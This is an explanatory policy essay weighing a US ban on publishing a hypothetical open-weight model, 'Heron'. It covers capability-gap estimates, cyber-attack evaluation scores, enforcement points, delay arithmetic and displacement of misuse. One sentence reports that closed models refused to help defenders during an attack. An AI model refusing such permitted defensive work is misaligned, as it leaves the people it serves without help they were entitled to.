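Closed models usually reach customers before anyone can download a model of similar ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by comparing each major open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored about as well as Claude Fable 5.1 had 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4. The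 best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other estimates of the general gap are longer. Epoch AI found an average of four months from January 2026, and in CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched an OpenAI model released six months earlier. The measured gap also depends on the test. On a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87. On a private set that CAISI wrote, the scores were 42 and 61. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so those tests may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

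In cybersecurity, the best open model scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. One of AISI's tests was a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open model GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older, for about $46 a run instead of $85. Neither model faced active defenders, so the test probably overstates what either could do against a well-guarded company.

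AISI calls this gap "preparation time" for defenders, and it still existed on December 8. That day, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the new Kimi matched Mythos 5 on three harder simulated networks. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5 on June 9, and a model with similar results on these tests became available for download 148 days (about five months) later.

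### Where a ban could act

The law can most easily stop Larkfield itself, because it is an American company with offices and bank accounts. If Larkfield has already published Heron, or a foreign company publishes something similar, the government has to find someone else to regulate. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after publication, "but only at the right chokepoints", meaning businesses that many users have to go through.

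MacCarthy would apply a ban to platforms such as Hugging Face, where most people go to find open models. The site could delete Heron and automatically reject exact copies, since software can recognise an identical file. Retrained or compressed versions are harder to recognise because the numbers in the file are different, and Hugging Face's two million public models include many such versions. People could also share the file through foreign sites or BitTorrent.

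**Cloud providers.** The best open models are too large for most people to run at home. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, which would fill 1.1 terabytes of memory even at one byte each. Most users therefore rent computers or pay a company to run the model for them. One such company, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) a day by August 2026, twice what OpenAI's API had handled in late March, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). A ban could quickly stop Fireworks from offering Heron. It would be harder to enforce against someone who rents computers and installs Heron privately, because cloud providers don't normally inspect what their customers run. Enforcement through cloud providers also wouldn't reach smaller models that people can run on their own computers.

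A ban would work best on large commercial users such as banks and hospitals, but these are also the users least likely to attack anyone. Supporters of restriction object that use-based rules bind hospitals but not criminals. Once the weights are public, the same objection applies to a ban.

A ban cannot erase private copies, and a developer's own rules don't stop people who ignore them. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open models were used in Chinese military work, which Meta's licence prohibited.

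American law also has little direct power over foreign developers. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the Trump administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which requires American firms to get a licence before selling listed companies controlled goods and technology. That could make it harder for a Chinese laboratory to train new models, but it wouldn't stop the laboratory from releasing a model it had already trained.

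Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask whether a ban could be implemented and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, roughly a country's control over the technology it depends on. The companies best placed to enforce a ban are American and have customers all over the world, so a ban that relied on them could take a model away from a Brazilian hospital even if Brazil's government had no objection to it.

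#### Driving models underground

MacCarthy accepts that some people would still get a banned model. But he argues that a ban would make it as unattractive to ordinary users as anything else on the dark web. He adds that governments outlaw guns and child pornography even though criminals find ways to get them.

How much a partly effective ban helps depends on which offenders the government fears. Fraud and harassment grow with the number of people who find them easy, so a ban that deters nine in ten casual offenders would prevent a lot of harm. It would do much less against a skilled group planning one very destructive attack, because the group needs only one copy of the model. Guns are an imperfect comparison because each one has to be made and smuggled separately, while one person with Heron can copy it for everyone else.

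MacCarthy would ban only models that fail a safety assessment, so honest users could switch to an open model that passed. But a defender might need a banned model during an attack if other models refuse to help, as they did after the break-in at Hugging Face.

### How much time a ban could buy

Suppose the United States bans Heron's publication before anyone has a copy, and foreign developers continue their work. The ban delays public access only until one of them publishes a model that can do the same things.

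Let *L* be the time between the first closed model with a given ability and the first foreign open model with it. Let *a* be the time between that closed model and the day Larkfield wants to publish. The ban delays the ability's appearance in an open model by *L* − *a*, or not at all if *a* is larger than *L*. For general ability, the table sets *L* at 64 days, the gap on Raschka's index when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out. For cybersecurity, it uses Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months.

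| When Larkfield wants to publish Heron | Delay in general ability | Delay in cyber ability |
|---|---|---|
| The day the first closed model with its abilities appears | 64 days | 6 to 7 months |
| 60 days later | 4 days | 4 to 5 months |
| 175 days later, like Ergo | None | 1 to 5 weeks |

Blocking the release of Amazon's Ergo would have kept an American model off the market without keeping its level of general ability from anyone. When Ergo came out on December 1, Kimi K3.1 Pro had already been available for 27 days and had a higher score on Raschka's index.

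These figures are rough. The cyber delays may be too long, because Epoch AI appears to have counted back from October, but the model it tested, GLM-5.3, was released by August. Either delay would be shorter if foreign developers distilled a hosted version of Heron, and longer if they had relied on American open models to improve their own. Raschka also notes that laboratories may reach a given score privately before they sell the model. A government that tests models at that stage would have more time to prepare, with or without a ban.

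The delay could be much longer if China restricted publication too, since the best open models come from Chinese and American companies. Uren reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open weights. A month later, Webster (2026) wrote in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government hadn't decided. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping had called for open source, but also for "security and controllability". MacCarthy hopes China and the United States will reach an agreement, and notes that they already cooperate against child pornography networks and online scam centres. If China acted alone, American open models would catch up about three months later, judging by the current gap between Kimi and Ergo.

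#### What has to happen before the time runs out

Delaying a model's release helps only if people use the time to protect themselves. For example, a closed model might find a flaw in software used by 1,000 hospitals, and Heron might be able to exploit the same flaw. If 100 hospitals install the repair each month, all 1,000 are exposed if Larkfield publishes immediately, 800 if it waits two months and 300 if it waits seven. If the hospitals don't start installing the repair until the weights are online, all 1,000 are exposed however long Larkfield waits.

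Defenders therefore need early access to the closed model, and software companies need to fix the flaws it finds. The fixes also have to reach users quickly, because Epoch AI's Firefox test showed that attackers can use a model to learn from a published fix before users receive it. Six or seven months might be enough for a browser that updates itself, but hospitals and power companies often run old equipment that is hard to update.

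The delay is less useful against biological weapons. A government could improve the screening of DNA orders within months if it already had the legal power and the money, but vaccines and new laboratory rules usually take longer. A two-month delay would hardly help unless the work had begun well before.

A ban also has to be repeated for every new model. Blocking Heron gives defenders time to prepare for Heron's capabilities, but not for its successor's. If repairs take longer than the gap between closed and open models, defenders will fall further behind with each generation even if every ban works.

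Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues against spending political effort on a ban now. It says criminals will probably do limited damage with open models first, and governments will then act quickly. It argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times more effective, and that one small attack would be enough to bring in a ban. But it also says that such attacks are rare and AI is improving fast, so there may be no small attack to serve as a warning. Another problem with waiting is that a ban passed after the first disaster would apply to the next model but leave the one that caused the disaster on people's computers.

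### Whether a ban would make misuse harder to see

Opponents also argue that restrictions push people towards places where nobody can monitor them. *The Open Weight Paradox* predicts that if governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to informal copies and to providers not bound by Western rules.

The paper's evidence comes from comparable restrictions, not from government bans on models. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The case shows that people will take large risks to get around a control, but not how many chips the control kept out. In a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent said they suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had prohibited. That figure combines suspicion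 with evidence, and it concerns workplace rules about websites that were legal and easy to reach.

The export order of June 2026 is a closer test. According to an article in Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of Anthropic shutting down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and advertised it as a model that any company could run on its own hardware, regardless of borders. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that the government's reversal showed how hard the restriction was to sustain while people could get comparable abilities elsewhere. But Z.ai must have been preparing its model long before the order, and neither article shows how many of Anthropic's customers switched.

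Even if many did, that would mainly be a warning about restricting hosted models. A customer who moves from Fable to a private copy of GLM-5.2 leaves a service that keeps records for one that keeps none. A ban on publishing weights wouldn't reduce what the developer can see, because the developer of an open model already can't see what people do with it. It would reduce what companies such as Fireworks can see, and they could watch for attacks by the customers whose models they run. If a ban stopped those companies from offering Heron, honest customers would probably choose another model, while some dishonest ones would run Heron on their own machines, where no company could monitor them.

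The displacement argument is therefore weakest when a ban is narrow and legal models can do most of the same tasks. It is much stronger against a ban on all capable open models, because hospitals, researchers and small companies would then also have a reason to look for illegal copies, and criminals would be harder to pick out among them.

*The Open Weight Paradox* favors controlling the hardware instead, using chips that can prove what they are running. That could let a government detect a dangerous use of Heron even on a private copy. But the chips people already own don't work this way, and the paper acknowledges the danger to civil liberties. Requiring chips to report what their owners are computing would be far more intrusive than banning the publication of one file.
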